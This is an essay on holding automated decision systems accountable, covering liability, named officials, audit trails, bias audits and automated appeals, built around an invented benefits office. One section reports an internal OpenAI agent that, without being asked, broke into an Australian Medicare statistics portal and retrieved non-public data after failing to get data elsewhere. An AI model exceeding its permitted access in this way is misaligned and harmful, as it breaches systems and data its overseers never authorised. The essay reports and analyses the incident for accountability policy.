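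| Company's liability for its chatbot (*Moffatt*) | None, and he didn't need them | Yes, cheaply | A small award | In effect, yes |
| Claim against the vendor (*Mobley*) | Evidence of a pattern | Yes, slowly | None yet | No |

The sanction column is the best argument for the proposal, because a company can pay damages or a fine and can also order the repair. But either one prompts a repair only if it costs more than the fault saves. Suppose again that the benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people because it counts student loans as income, and that each loses £3,000. If ten of them sue and win, the office pays £30,000. It owed them that money anyway, so the judgments cost it nothing apart from legal fees, and it keeps the £2.97 million it owes the other 990. Liability starts to have an effect when the victims can sue together, as the Robodebt recipients did, or when a regulator can impose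 a fine without waiting for a victim to sue, as in the Uber case.

Contracts can then move the cost away from whoever could prevent the harm. A vendor might cap its liability to the office at a year's fees, say £500,000. If all 1,000 claimants recovered their money, the office would bear the other £2.5 million, although only the vendor can retrain the system. Many contracts also require the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring against the vendor. The claimant can't see these terms and gets her money either way, but the vendor has less incentive to prevent the harm. An office that signed such a contract has in practice agreed to answer for software it can't alter.

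The problem of many hands also returns once she has to pick a defendant. Porter and colleagues use a broad test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. When they apply it to a fatal collision between a crewed vessel and an autonomous ship with salt-degraded sensors, several actors' omissions count as causes. A wrongful refusal could likewise depend on a vendor training on old files, a tax office sending a wrong figure and a director setting the threshold too high. Porter and colleagues stress that being a cause doesn't make someone liable. A court can decide who is liable if it has enough evidence, but the companies hold much of it, and CK's five-year wait for an explanation of her credit score shows how long a company can rely on trade secrecy.

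Liability doesn't reliably give the person affected by a decision a reason for it or a second decision. Where liability works, it acts on the system as a whole, and does so better than a human in each case would.

### Questioning OpenAI about a Medicare portal

Companies can also answer to forums other than courts. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, without being asked to, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient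 records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney.

The incident differs from a benefits refusal because the agent decided nothing about any individual, but it shows what a forum can get from a company by questioning a person. Kwon apologised. He told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he agreed that without its email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and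 looked for their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also appeared, both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the government, and both would welcome a law that required it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

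A fine would have produced none of these answers, and it might not have hurt OpenAI much. The company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing past incidents, so a fine of US$3.5 million would have equaled about a week of that spending. The admission about discretion was probably the most useful thing the committee obtained, because it revealed a gap in the law that a penalty for this one breach would have left open.

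The hearing's effect on OpenAI's conduct is harder to establish. Kwon described real-time monitoring of models in training and a new practice of notifying victims at once, and said OpenAI had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. But OpenAI made that report the week before he testified, so publicity over the earlier breaches is as likely to have prompted the change. The committee also had to take much of his account on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear.

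On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, including on companies that fail to report incidents quickly. One recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by its model. The legislation is due in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

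Documents that a minister tabled on 23 November, at a senator's request, showed that the government left OpenAI's email unread for almost 36 hours and took nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office. Kwon could not have told the committee this. The government has not released the full review, and the prime minister suggested that national security was the reason. A parliament that questions only the company will miss what the public body did, and in a benefits office the public body chose the system.

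### A named official who answers for the system

Kwon answered because OpenAI chose to send him. Another design names the person who will answer in advance. That person makes none of the individual decisions, but has a defined area of responsibility, the power to change what happens in it, and something to lose. Kiener suggests something close to this, that an institution could require people in certain posts to declare themselves answerable. British banking has a working version of the design.

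The UK's Senior Managers Regime began in 2016. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards had complained that senior bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Regulators must now approve each senior manager before she takes up the post. A written statement sets out her responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what, so that gaps are visible. If the bank breaks the rules in her area, regulators can fine or ban her, but they must prove that she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally intended managers to prove their own innocence, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

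The case nearest to AI concerns an ordinary computer system. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not written or operated the software, but the regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure TSB had proper assurance from its main supplier that the supplier was ready. By the same standard, the director of a benefits office could not answer for an AI system by pointing to its vendor, and a contract that passed the cost back to the office would not protect her.

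*Reasonable steps* is a fair standard for someone who can't foresee individual errors. The director could still know that her system had trouble with student loans and decide whether to look into it. The standard is also a form of process accountability, which the experiments suggest can improve judgment. Applying it to AI takes work because nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority for guidance on what senior managers need to know about AI systems that may harm customers.

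*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes making a named person responsible for every consequential decision about frontier AI, such as releasing a model or letting agents run. Before anyone acts, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, including the challengers' names, while the public would get a summary naming the person responsible. If somebody overrode a warning and harm followed, the record would identify that person.

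Like the banking regulators, they would judge the decision by what its owner knew and did at the time, not by how it turned out. They warn that judging by outcomes leads surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates down. They also insist that a record gives only answerability, and write that "the name is decoration" if no correction or sanction can follow from the record.

They want companies that merely use AI to keep the same kind of record for "every consequential decision," but each of the benefits office's 100,000 decisions is consequential for the claimant. Putting a name on each one would bring back the nominal reviewer. Their proposal for AI agents suits the office better. Every agent would have an owner, a purpose stated in one line and only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it would shut down on a set date unless someone renewed it. A director who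 had to renew the benefits system each year would have to decide, under her own name, whether 4,000 wrongful refusals were still acceptable.

Some governments have begun to assign accountability for AI to particular people, but with few obligations or consequences attached. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells organisations to appoint an executive accountable for the risks from their use of AI. According to ANU Cybernetics' tracker of agencies' transparency statements, Australia's health department calls its Chief Digital Information Officer its "AI Accountable Official" and invites questions and incident reports. A claimant then knows which office to write to, but the title alone doesn't require its holder to reply with reasons or to face consequences for a poor reply.

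### Do named-official regimes change conduct?

There is little direct evidence of the regime's effects. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated its own regime in 2020, about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to give their regulator that answer. Regulators have fined few people under the regime, which could mean that managers now take more care or that cases are hard to prove. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job for another three years.

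Better evidence that personal exposure matters comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares bankers who married before and after the law began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Those who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed, and their banks borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. A banker's wedding date has little to do with his prudence, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. However, these men risked losing their household wealth, a much heavier threat than a fine of £81,620.

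Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This helps explain how such a practice might start. However, the study gives no success rate, and the researchers concede that none of the theories they draw on shows that their measures will work.

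Even if a named official does become more careful, fear of blame may make her careful about the wrong thing. Newspapers and ministers tend to notice benefits paid to people who weren't entitled to them, while a family denied money it was owed rarely makes the news. An official who expects to answer only for the first kind of error can protect herself by raising the threshold, and more people will lose their claims. The bankers' example doesn't raise this problem, because caution in a bank mostly protects depositors. In the benefits office, whoever questions the director would need to estimate wrongful refusals from a random sample of files, because appeals would miss the people who never made one.

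## Audit trails as a basis for accountability

A reviewer who draws a random sample of refused claims can judge the refusals only if she can find out how the system reached them. An office can keep an audit trail that records this for each decision. Under this proposal, a complete enough record could replace the officer who remembers the case and explains it. An LSE blog post argues that a computer system's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats.

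Human officers set a fairly low standard for explaining past decisions. An officer who clears thirty files a day will have decided more than 3,000 others by the time a tribunal asks about one of them six months later, and she will probably reread her own letter and infer what she must have thought. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) points out, however, that people can explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, whereas an AI system can't if its designers stored nothing. A well-designed system can store its inputs and intermediate steps exactly. The paper concludes that the law should for now hold AI to about the same standard of explanation as people, which means that designers have to decide in advance what to keep.

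### Recording the rule, and recording the process

An office may have good reasons to keep its rules secret. For example, a tax authority that published how it picks people to investigate would help them avoid investigation. In *Accountable algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues looked for a way to guarantee *procedural regularity* to outsiders while the rules stay secret, meaning that outsiders could check that the office applied one rule, fixed in advance, to everybody.

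An office can use two tools from cryptography to show that it followed a fixed rule without disclosing the rule. It first publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the rule. The string reveals nothing about the rule but no longer matches if anyone changes the rule. For each decision, the office then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify that the committed rule produced the result. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk on the same approach, describes audit logs whose integrity the public could check, so a claimant could be sure that nobody had made up a special rule for her.

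Checking for procedural regularity gives a strong but narrow guarantee. Centrelink's income averaging could have passed the check every time and still raised unlawful debts. *Accountable Algorithms* therefore treats procedural regularity as a basis for further investigation, for example into whether a system discriminates or breaks the law.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls for records of much more than the rule. It borrows from English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons. English courts mostly review how an official reached a decision rather than its merits, for example whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A court can review an automated system the same way, without understanding the model, by examining which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on, and what data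 the system used for the claimant.

Cobbe and colleagues call a process *reviewable* if people have kept suitable records at each of four stages:

- *Commissioning* covers why the organisation wanted the system, what it asked its suppliers for and what its impact assessment found.
- *Model building* covers where the data came from, how developers cleaned it, and how they trained and tested the model.
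- *Decision-making* covers the inputs, the outputs, what staff did with them and what happened to the person afterwards.
- *Investigation* covers audits, their findings and what the organisation has disclosed to whom.

Robodebt shows why the first stage matters. The log of a single debt would have looked fine, since the arithmetic was usually right. The method was at fault, and the evidence was in the 2014 legal warning and the cabinet proposal that omitted it. The Royal Commission could use those papers because officials had kept them and the Commission had the power to demand them.

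The records also have to show what happened, because practice tends to drift from the written procedure. A manual may require an officer to consider every recommended refusal, but an investigator needs a timestamp to discover that the officer had the file open for four seconds.

### The record of one refusal

Suppose the invented benefits office refuses a woman's claim in March and tells her she has lived in the area for only four months. An adequate record of that refusal would look something like this.

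| Part of the record | Entry for her claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Residence of four months, from an address register; savings of £2,100, from her form; a caseworker's note that she "seems evasive" |
| System version | Release 7.2, with a copy of the model in use that day |
| Instructions | The residence and savings rules, as staff worded them for the system |
| Output | A score of 0.41 and a recommendation to refuse |
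| Threshold | Approve at 0.60 or above |
| Later edits | An officer cut a sentence about savings from the letter |
| Who acted | The officer's name, and the 40 seconds for which she had the file open |

The woman appeals in November with a lease that proves seven months' residence. An investigator first runs release 7.2 on the stored inputs. If the score isn't 0.41, the record is incomplete and the investigator can't rely on any later test. If it is, the investigator changes the residence to seven months and reruns the claim. The score rises only to 0.52, so the letter gave an incomplete reason. Deleting the caseworker's note as well raises it to 0.71. The office now knows that the wrong date and a stray remark in the note together caused the woman to lose her benefit, and it knows who wrote the remark. Questioning an officer who had read the same note could not establish as much.

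Doshi-Velez and colleagues think an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why two similar cases had different results. The investigator's runs address the first two. To answer the third, she also needs the record of the neighbour's successful claim, in the same format.

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A log could therefore comply with the Act without holding enough information to re-run a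 single refusal, and the Act would allow the office to delete it in September, two months before the woman appealed. The Act also gives her no right to see the log. The logging duties don't apply to benefits systems until December 2027.

### Testing a system on thousands of altered cases

Re-running a decision is most valuable when somebody suspects discrimination. A manager accused of favouring men may lie, or may not know why she chose as she did, so courts have to infer her motives from whatever evidence there is. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that, with an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of any candidate and see whether the decision changes. She can do this for ten thousand candidates in an afternoon. The same test wouldn't work on a manager, because she would remember the first file when she saw the second.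 Researchers do send employers matched fictitious applications, but these reveal a tendency across many decisions and can't establish whether a particular applicant was discriminated against.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The *screener* gives each applicant a score. The *trainer* produces the screener by searching past data for the rule that best predicts a chosen outcome. If the benefits office trained its system to predict which claims its officers used to refuse, the system will have learned the officers' mistakes. An investigator who re-ran only the screener might find that it disadvantages people with two jobs without learning why. She could find out from the training data and the chosen outcome, if the office had kept them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store all of these components and open them to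 examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

Testing for bias also requires data that an office might prefer not to hold. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that nobody can identify proxies for age in a data set that doesn't record age. An office that deletes ethnicity from its files to show good faith makes it harder to check whether it discriminates.

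In August 2026 an independent researcher published a tool that tests individual hiring decisions in this way. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes resetting a candidate's protected traits, such as sex, race and age group, to a common baseline meant to represent the favoured group, and then scoring the candidate again. The bias in the decision is the difference between the two scores:

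Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)

Here *s* is the scoring system, *x* is the candidate's file and *x*′ is the same file with the traits reset. The tool flags a decision if the reset moves the candidate across the pass mark. In the worked example, a rejected candidate scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 after the reset, enough to advance.

The tool also attributes 9.8 points of the difference to the candidate's sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to 21.5 points of a total shift of 38.1, so the breakdown leaves out more than two-fifths of the effect. Barach derives the breakdown from a simpler model that approximates the scoring system, whereas the total comes from the scoring system itself. When a re-run and a written explanation disagree, the office should rely on the re-run.

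Barach ran the tests alone, on scoring systems that Barach had also trained, so the tests involve no real hiring decisions. In the main data set, of US census records, "advancing" stood for earning more than $50,000 a year. The second data set concerned the risk of reoffending. Of 14,653 test records, about 130 belonged to people who were rejected because of their protected traits. An auditor who read the 5 per cent of files with the largest shifts would find 55 per cent of these people, while one who chose files by group membership would find 6 per cent. This result is less useful than it sounds, because the re-run already identifies everyone the paper counts as harmed, meaning those whose rejection turns into an acceptance after the reset. An auditor could read those 130 files instead.

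When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions, women's acceptance rate rose from 8 per cent of men's to 45 per cent, still far below the 80 per cent that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and working hours, which the tool counts as merit, are correlated with the protected traits. Re-running a decision with a trait changed can show whether the system used that trait, but a system can also disadvantage women through features that nobody thought to change.

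### A system that records its own steps

A system that turns a file into one score is easy to rerun, but an AI agent that works through a case in many steps also needs a record of those steps. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, April 2026) describes a design for such a record. It divides the work into nine kinds of operation, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules, arguing against the provisional conclusion and deciding whether a human must look at the case. The system adds each output to a ledger and logs its reason for choosing each step before taking it.

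Each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own content and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, the sign ‖ joins the two pieces together, and SHA256 is a standard function whose result changes completely if its input changes. If somebody alters the fifth entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. But an office that holds the whole chain could alter the fifth entry and recompute every fingerprint from that entry on, so someone outside the office needs a copy of the latest fingerprint. The chain also does not ensure that the entries are true.

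Seck tested the design on eleven appeals against American health insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and compared it with two simpler set-ups that gave a language model the same documents and a careful prompt. ReAct produced a decision in a single pass, while Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan and then followed it. Seck counted *silent errors*, meaning wrong decisions that would have taken effect without alerting a human. The paper's totals don't match its case-by-case results.

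| | Seck's system | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, as stated | 10 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Correct, counted case by case | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Silent errors, as stated | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Silent errors, counted case by case | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The recount doesn't change the ranking. But Seck, who ran the tests alone, picked the eleven cases to expose particular weaknesses and concedes that they are too few for confidence in the accuracy figures. The comparison was also uneven, because the two simpler set-ups could not refer a case to a human, so all their mistakes counted as silent. According to the case-by-case results, Seck's system stopped seven of the eleven cases for human review, including the two it got wrong. Neither mistake was therefore silent, but an office that sent every case to a human would also have no silent errors.

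The ledger is more promising than the scores. In one case, a patient wanted surgery at two levels of the spine and qualified for only one. The system first reached the right answer, partial approval, but then challenged that answer and switched to full approval. The new answer also failed the system's challenge, and the system referred the case to a human. A reviewer with the ledger could go straight to the step where the system changed its answer, instead of starting again with only the final answer.

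### Records that nobody can read, get or repeat

Seck's demonstration cases took at least 13 steps each. At that rate, the benefits office's 100,000 decisions a year would produce at least 1.3 million entries. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide things just as too little can, sometimes by design. They want an organisation to work out who is likely to ask for an account, then keep the records that forum can use. A tribunal might need one page with the woman's inputs and the results of the re-runs, while a regulator would want a year's error rates. A full record also endangers the people in it, because the police could take an interest in a file of everything an office knew and inferred about a claimant.

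Companies may also refuse to hand over records. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the software was a third party's intellectual property. An office can deal with this when it buys the system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* suggests that governments weigh bidders' commitments to openness alongside their prices and make data-sharing a condition of the contract. For records that have disappeared, Doshi-Velez and colleagues point to remedies that courts already use. A judge can draw inferences against the party that could have supplied the information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping. If the benefits office had deleted its logs and a tribunal drew such an inference, the office would probably have to pay the claim, so it has a good reason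 to keep them.

A third, newer problem is that an AI system's decision may not be reproducible. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and colleagues counted reproducibility among AI's strengths, and for a scoring formula it still is. But an agent built on a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, looks things up in sources that change, and depends on a model that the vendor may update or withdraw. Seck's paper may contain an example. It lists the spinal surgery case in one place as a 15-step run with the result "partial", and describes it in another as an 18-step run that ended in full approval. Either the system handled the same case differently on two occasions or one of the accounts is a mistake.

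An office can reduce the problem by storing the results of each look-up and, where the vendor allows it, a copy of the model. It can also run a disputed claim through the agent twenty times. If the agent refuses the claim eleven times and approves it nine times, the investigator can't say what caused the original refusal, but she has found that the outcome was close to chance. Few tribunals would uphold such a refusal.

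### Who answers for what is in the record?

Even a complete, readable and repeatable record only informs a forum. The investigator who found the caseworker's note still needs somebody to decide that such remarks should not affect claims, apply that decision to everyone else, and face consequences if it happens again. Most people who are wrongly refused never appeal, so nobody will open their records unless an official has a duty to look. A record also leaves out whatever nobody thought to log. OpenAI's logs might show when its agent entered the Medicare portal, but the committee had to ask Kwon why nobody had contacted ministers.

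*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can make it harder to hold the responsible people accountable. When we blame someone, we respond partly to their reasons for acting. A system that lists its reasons for a refusal can therefore seem to deserve blame, which draws attention away from the company that built it.

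Explanations can also shift blame onto the decision subject. A letter telling a woman that she would have qualified with £500 less in savings suggests that she controlled the result. If the office refuses her again, it can reply that it told her what to do, although she had no control over the rule, the threshold or the choice of which fact to mention. Lima and colleagues warn that designers could exploit both impressions. They compare this with American discrimination law, which requires victims of unequal treatment to prove it. An employer that explains its decision to a victim appears to have given her the means to do so, though she neither controls nor understands the system.

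Their argument is conceptual. They cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, sometimes about as much as they blamed humans, but did not test whether adding an explanation increases the blame. They recommend favoring systems simple enough to understand without a separate explanation, and keeping the kind of records Cobbe and colleagues propose, which document the choices of the people involved.

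A language model with access to the record could perhaps answer a claimant's questions. At any hour, it could tell her which date the office had used, re-run her claim with the date on her lease, and explain the result in Polish or Somali. That would be better than many helplines and would meet part of the demand for answerability. The model would not have to be the one that decided her claim. That model has no memory of the case beyond what the office stored, and its account of its own reasoning may leave out what influenced it. Any model's answers are useful only if they come from the log or a fresh run.

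The law could also make those answers binding. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and a legislature could treat a benefits system's statements as the office's own, so that somebody there would have to honour them. But some of the claimant's questions will concern choices that the system never made. If she asks why the office keeps a threshold that wrongly refuses 4,000 people a year, the model can find the minutes of the meeting at which managers set it, but she may reasonably want to ask one of the managers.

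## Automated appeals

The woman who asks why the office keeps its threshold may want to talk to a manager, but most people who lose a claim just want it looked at again. A second machine could read the woman's objection and lease, reconsider her claim and change the decision if it was wrong. This would fit Huq's demand for a better decision, and if it worked, the office would not need a human to review claims any more than it needs one to decide them.

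### Where machines already handle disputes

The most cited example is eBay's dispute tool. When a buyer complains that a parcel never arrived or that the goods were not as described, the software asks both sides what happened, suggests the usual remedies and lets them negotiate. Colin Rule, who ran the service until 2011, said it handled about 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of which ended without an eBay employee getting involved.

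The figures from eBay's dispute software are weak evidence for automated appeals. That software mostly helps a buyer and a seller settle a dispute to which eBay is not a party, whereas a benefits claimant's dispute is with the office that runs the appeals software. Buyers also tend to want a refund for something like a broken lamp, and seldom object to eBay's rules.

Some arbitrators go further and use software to draft rulings. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a neutral person settle their dispute outside court. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses. Both sides must opt in. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the association trained the model on more than 1,500 of its own construction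 awards. The model summarises each side's case, lets both sides correct the summary, and drafts an award.

Despite the name, a human arbitrator makes the award. She can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and Dechert's law firm note *Arbitration* (2026) says that she issues the result and is responsible for it. It is less clear whether her review would be more than nominal. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association has published no firm guidance on how closely she must read the submissions. The claimant's $2,500 fee must cover administration as well as her pay, so she probably can't spend many hours on a large construction file.

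The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has hardly any record to judge it by. The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* reported one case on its docket in February 2026. The law firm newsletter Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued its first award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The savings that the American Arbitration Association (2025) had claimed the previous October, more than 35 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, can therefore only have been estimates.

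Estonia has no "robot judge", although Wired reported in March 2019 that its justice ministry wanted an AI system to decide small claims, with appeals going to a human judge. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story, as did Crootof's *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), which opens with an Estonian team designing software for claims of €7,000 or less. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the Wired report misleading and denied that it had ever had such a project, or even the ambition. It did hope to automate its order for payment procedure, which handles about half of Estonia's civil cases in a few fixed steps and which court officials already run largely by computer. Its two machine-learning projects at the time transcribed hearings and anonymised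 rulings.

### Complaints to platforms under EU law

Social media platforms come closer to automated appeals, because they reconsider millions of their own decisions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must reverse a decision if a user's complaint shows that it was wrong. Platforms may let software remove a post, but Article 20(6), as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, requires them to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone.

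The rule doesn't specify how much the staff must do. "Supervision" might mean that a person reads each complaint or that a manager samples a few hundred a week. Only the ban on purely automated decisions suggests that someone must read each one.

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Excluding Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes, they decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed the original decision in 39.1 per cent. If a person spent three minutes on each complaint, the platforms would need about 2,900 full-time reviewers in total.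 Companies of this size could employ that many, so volume alone doesn't excuse a platform for leaving people out of appeals.

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many complaints are read by a person. HateAid is a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Its report *Rights Without Reach* (2025) found processing times on TikTok and X so uniform that large-scale automation seemed likely, although neither platform labelled its decisions as automated. This is an inference about moderation in general, not complaints in particular. KPMG found that the article on complaint handling was among those that drew the most negative opinions from the platforms' auditors, but the article contains several duties besides human involvement. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a European Parliament question, asked the Commission how it enforces the ban on automated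 complaint decisions. It cited HateAid's finding that 24 per cent of complaints succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2 per cent in 2025.

Reversal rates can't show whether a platform reviews complaints well. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6 per cent of complaints and TikTok in 46.2 per cent. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes to begin with, or because its reviewers, human or automated, repeat the mistakes they are supposed to find.

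### What if the invented office automates its appeals?

In the hypothetical benefits office, the AI system wrongly refuses 4,000 people a year, and 3,748 errors remained after a human reviewer decided the appeals. Suppose the office replaces her with a second copy of the model that made the decisions. Because the copy tends to make the same mistakes, it reverses only 20 per cent of the wrong decisions it reviews, along with 1 per cent of the right ones. If people appeal at the same rates as before, it corrects 80 refusals and makes about ten new errors, so about 3,930 remain.

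But the copy costs almost nothing to run, so the office can let people appeal free from a phone and answer them within a minute. If five times as many people appeal as a result, they will include 2,000 who were wrongly refused and 4,800 whose claims the system decided correctly. The same poor reviewer then corrects 400 refusals and makes 48 new errors. This leaves 3,648 wrong decisions, a hundred fewer than the good human reviewer left.

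| Reviewer | Wrong decisions reversed | Right decisions reversed | Errors left at the old appeal rates | Errors left with five times the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75% | 5% | 3,748 | 2,740 |
| Copy of the same model | 20% | 1% | 3,930 | 3,648 |
| Equally accurate machine with unrelated errors | 96% | 4% | 3,654 | 2,272 |

Shared errors make the copy a worse reviewer, but easier access means that more of the people who need a review get one. In this example, the benefit of easier access outweighs the harm from shared errors once appeals rise to about 3.6 times the old rate.

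However, easier access could also improve human review. If appeals were just as easy to file but a person read them, only 2,740 errors would remain. There would be 6,800 appeals to read instead of 1,360, which at half an hour each is work for just over two full-time reviewers. An office that has saved a dozen salaries could afford them. Claimants would wait longer than a minute, but many would accept a two-week wait for a better chance of getting their money.

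The copy's 20 per cent is an average, and the copy probably does worse on some kinds of error. Suppose again that 1,000 of the refusals came from counting student loans as income. A copy that counts them the same way will reverse none of those refusals, however many people appeal. With five times the appeals, 500 people with student loans would be wrongly refused a second time. A cluster of successful appeals to the human reviewer would have alerted the office to the fault, but the copy gives no such warning. Its overall reversal rate is under 7 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the human, and a director could present that low rate to a parliamentary committee as proof that the system works well.

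### What would make a machine reviewer independent?

The last row of the table assumes a reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first system's. No real machine would meet that standard, because some files are hard for everyone, but the difference between that row and the one above it still shows how much independence matters. For a human reviewer, independence mostly means working for a different boss, but two pieces of software in different departments can be the same model. To judge their independence, an office would have to look at where their data, developers, instructions and interests overlap.

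If an office buys its reviewer from another developer, the reviewer may still repeat the first model's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models, which an office would want to buy, made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Using a copy of the same model may add another problem. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models asked to rate texts tend to favour their own writing, so a copy might rate the refusal letter too favourably.

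In a benefits office, using different data for the appeal matters more than using a different model. If the address register has the wrong date for a claimant's move, every model that relies on the register will refuse her. A reviewing system that obtains her lease has a source the first system lacked. An average model that uses new evidence from the claimant is therefore more independent, in the way that matters to her, than an excellent one that uses only the old file.

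The reviewer's instructions can also be independent. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers each automated the same New York speed limits. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving, even though the law was very simple. An office could therefore have a separate team write the reviewer's rules directly from the statute, without looking at the first system's rules. If the two systems disagree, either someone made a mistake or the law is unclear, and a person should look at the file.

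The reviewer's interests are the hardest to separate from the office's, because the office pays for the reviewer and sets it up. Somebody has to decide how sure the reviewer must be before it reverses a refusal, and an office that is over budget could quietly raise that threshold. A human reviewer under the same pressure can object, resign or talk to a journalist. In 2014, the department's own lawyers warned that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful. Software applies whatever threshold it is given. A tribunal or ombudsman could instead buy and configure the reviewer at the office's expense, and publish how many deliberately inserted errors it finds. That would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would also bring back people in a public body who answer for how the reviewer works.

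### Can a machine recognise that the rule itself is wrong?

A second automated system that averaged annual income over 26 fortnights would have confirmed every Robodebt calculation. Terry Carney reached a different result in 2017 because he compared the department's method with what the law required it to prove. A current language model given the Act and the method might well have identified the same problem, since these models are good at comparing rules with statutes.

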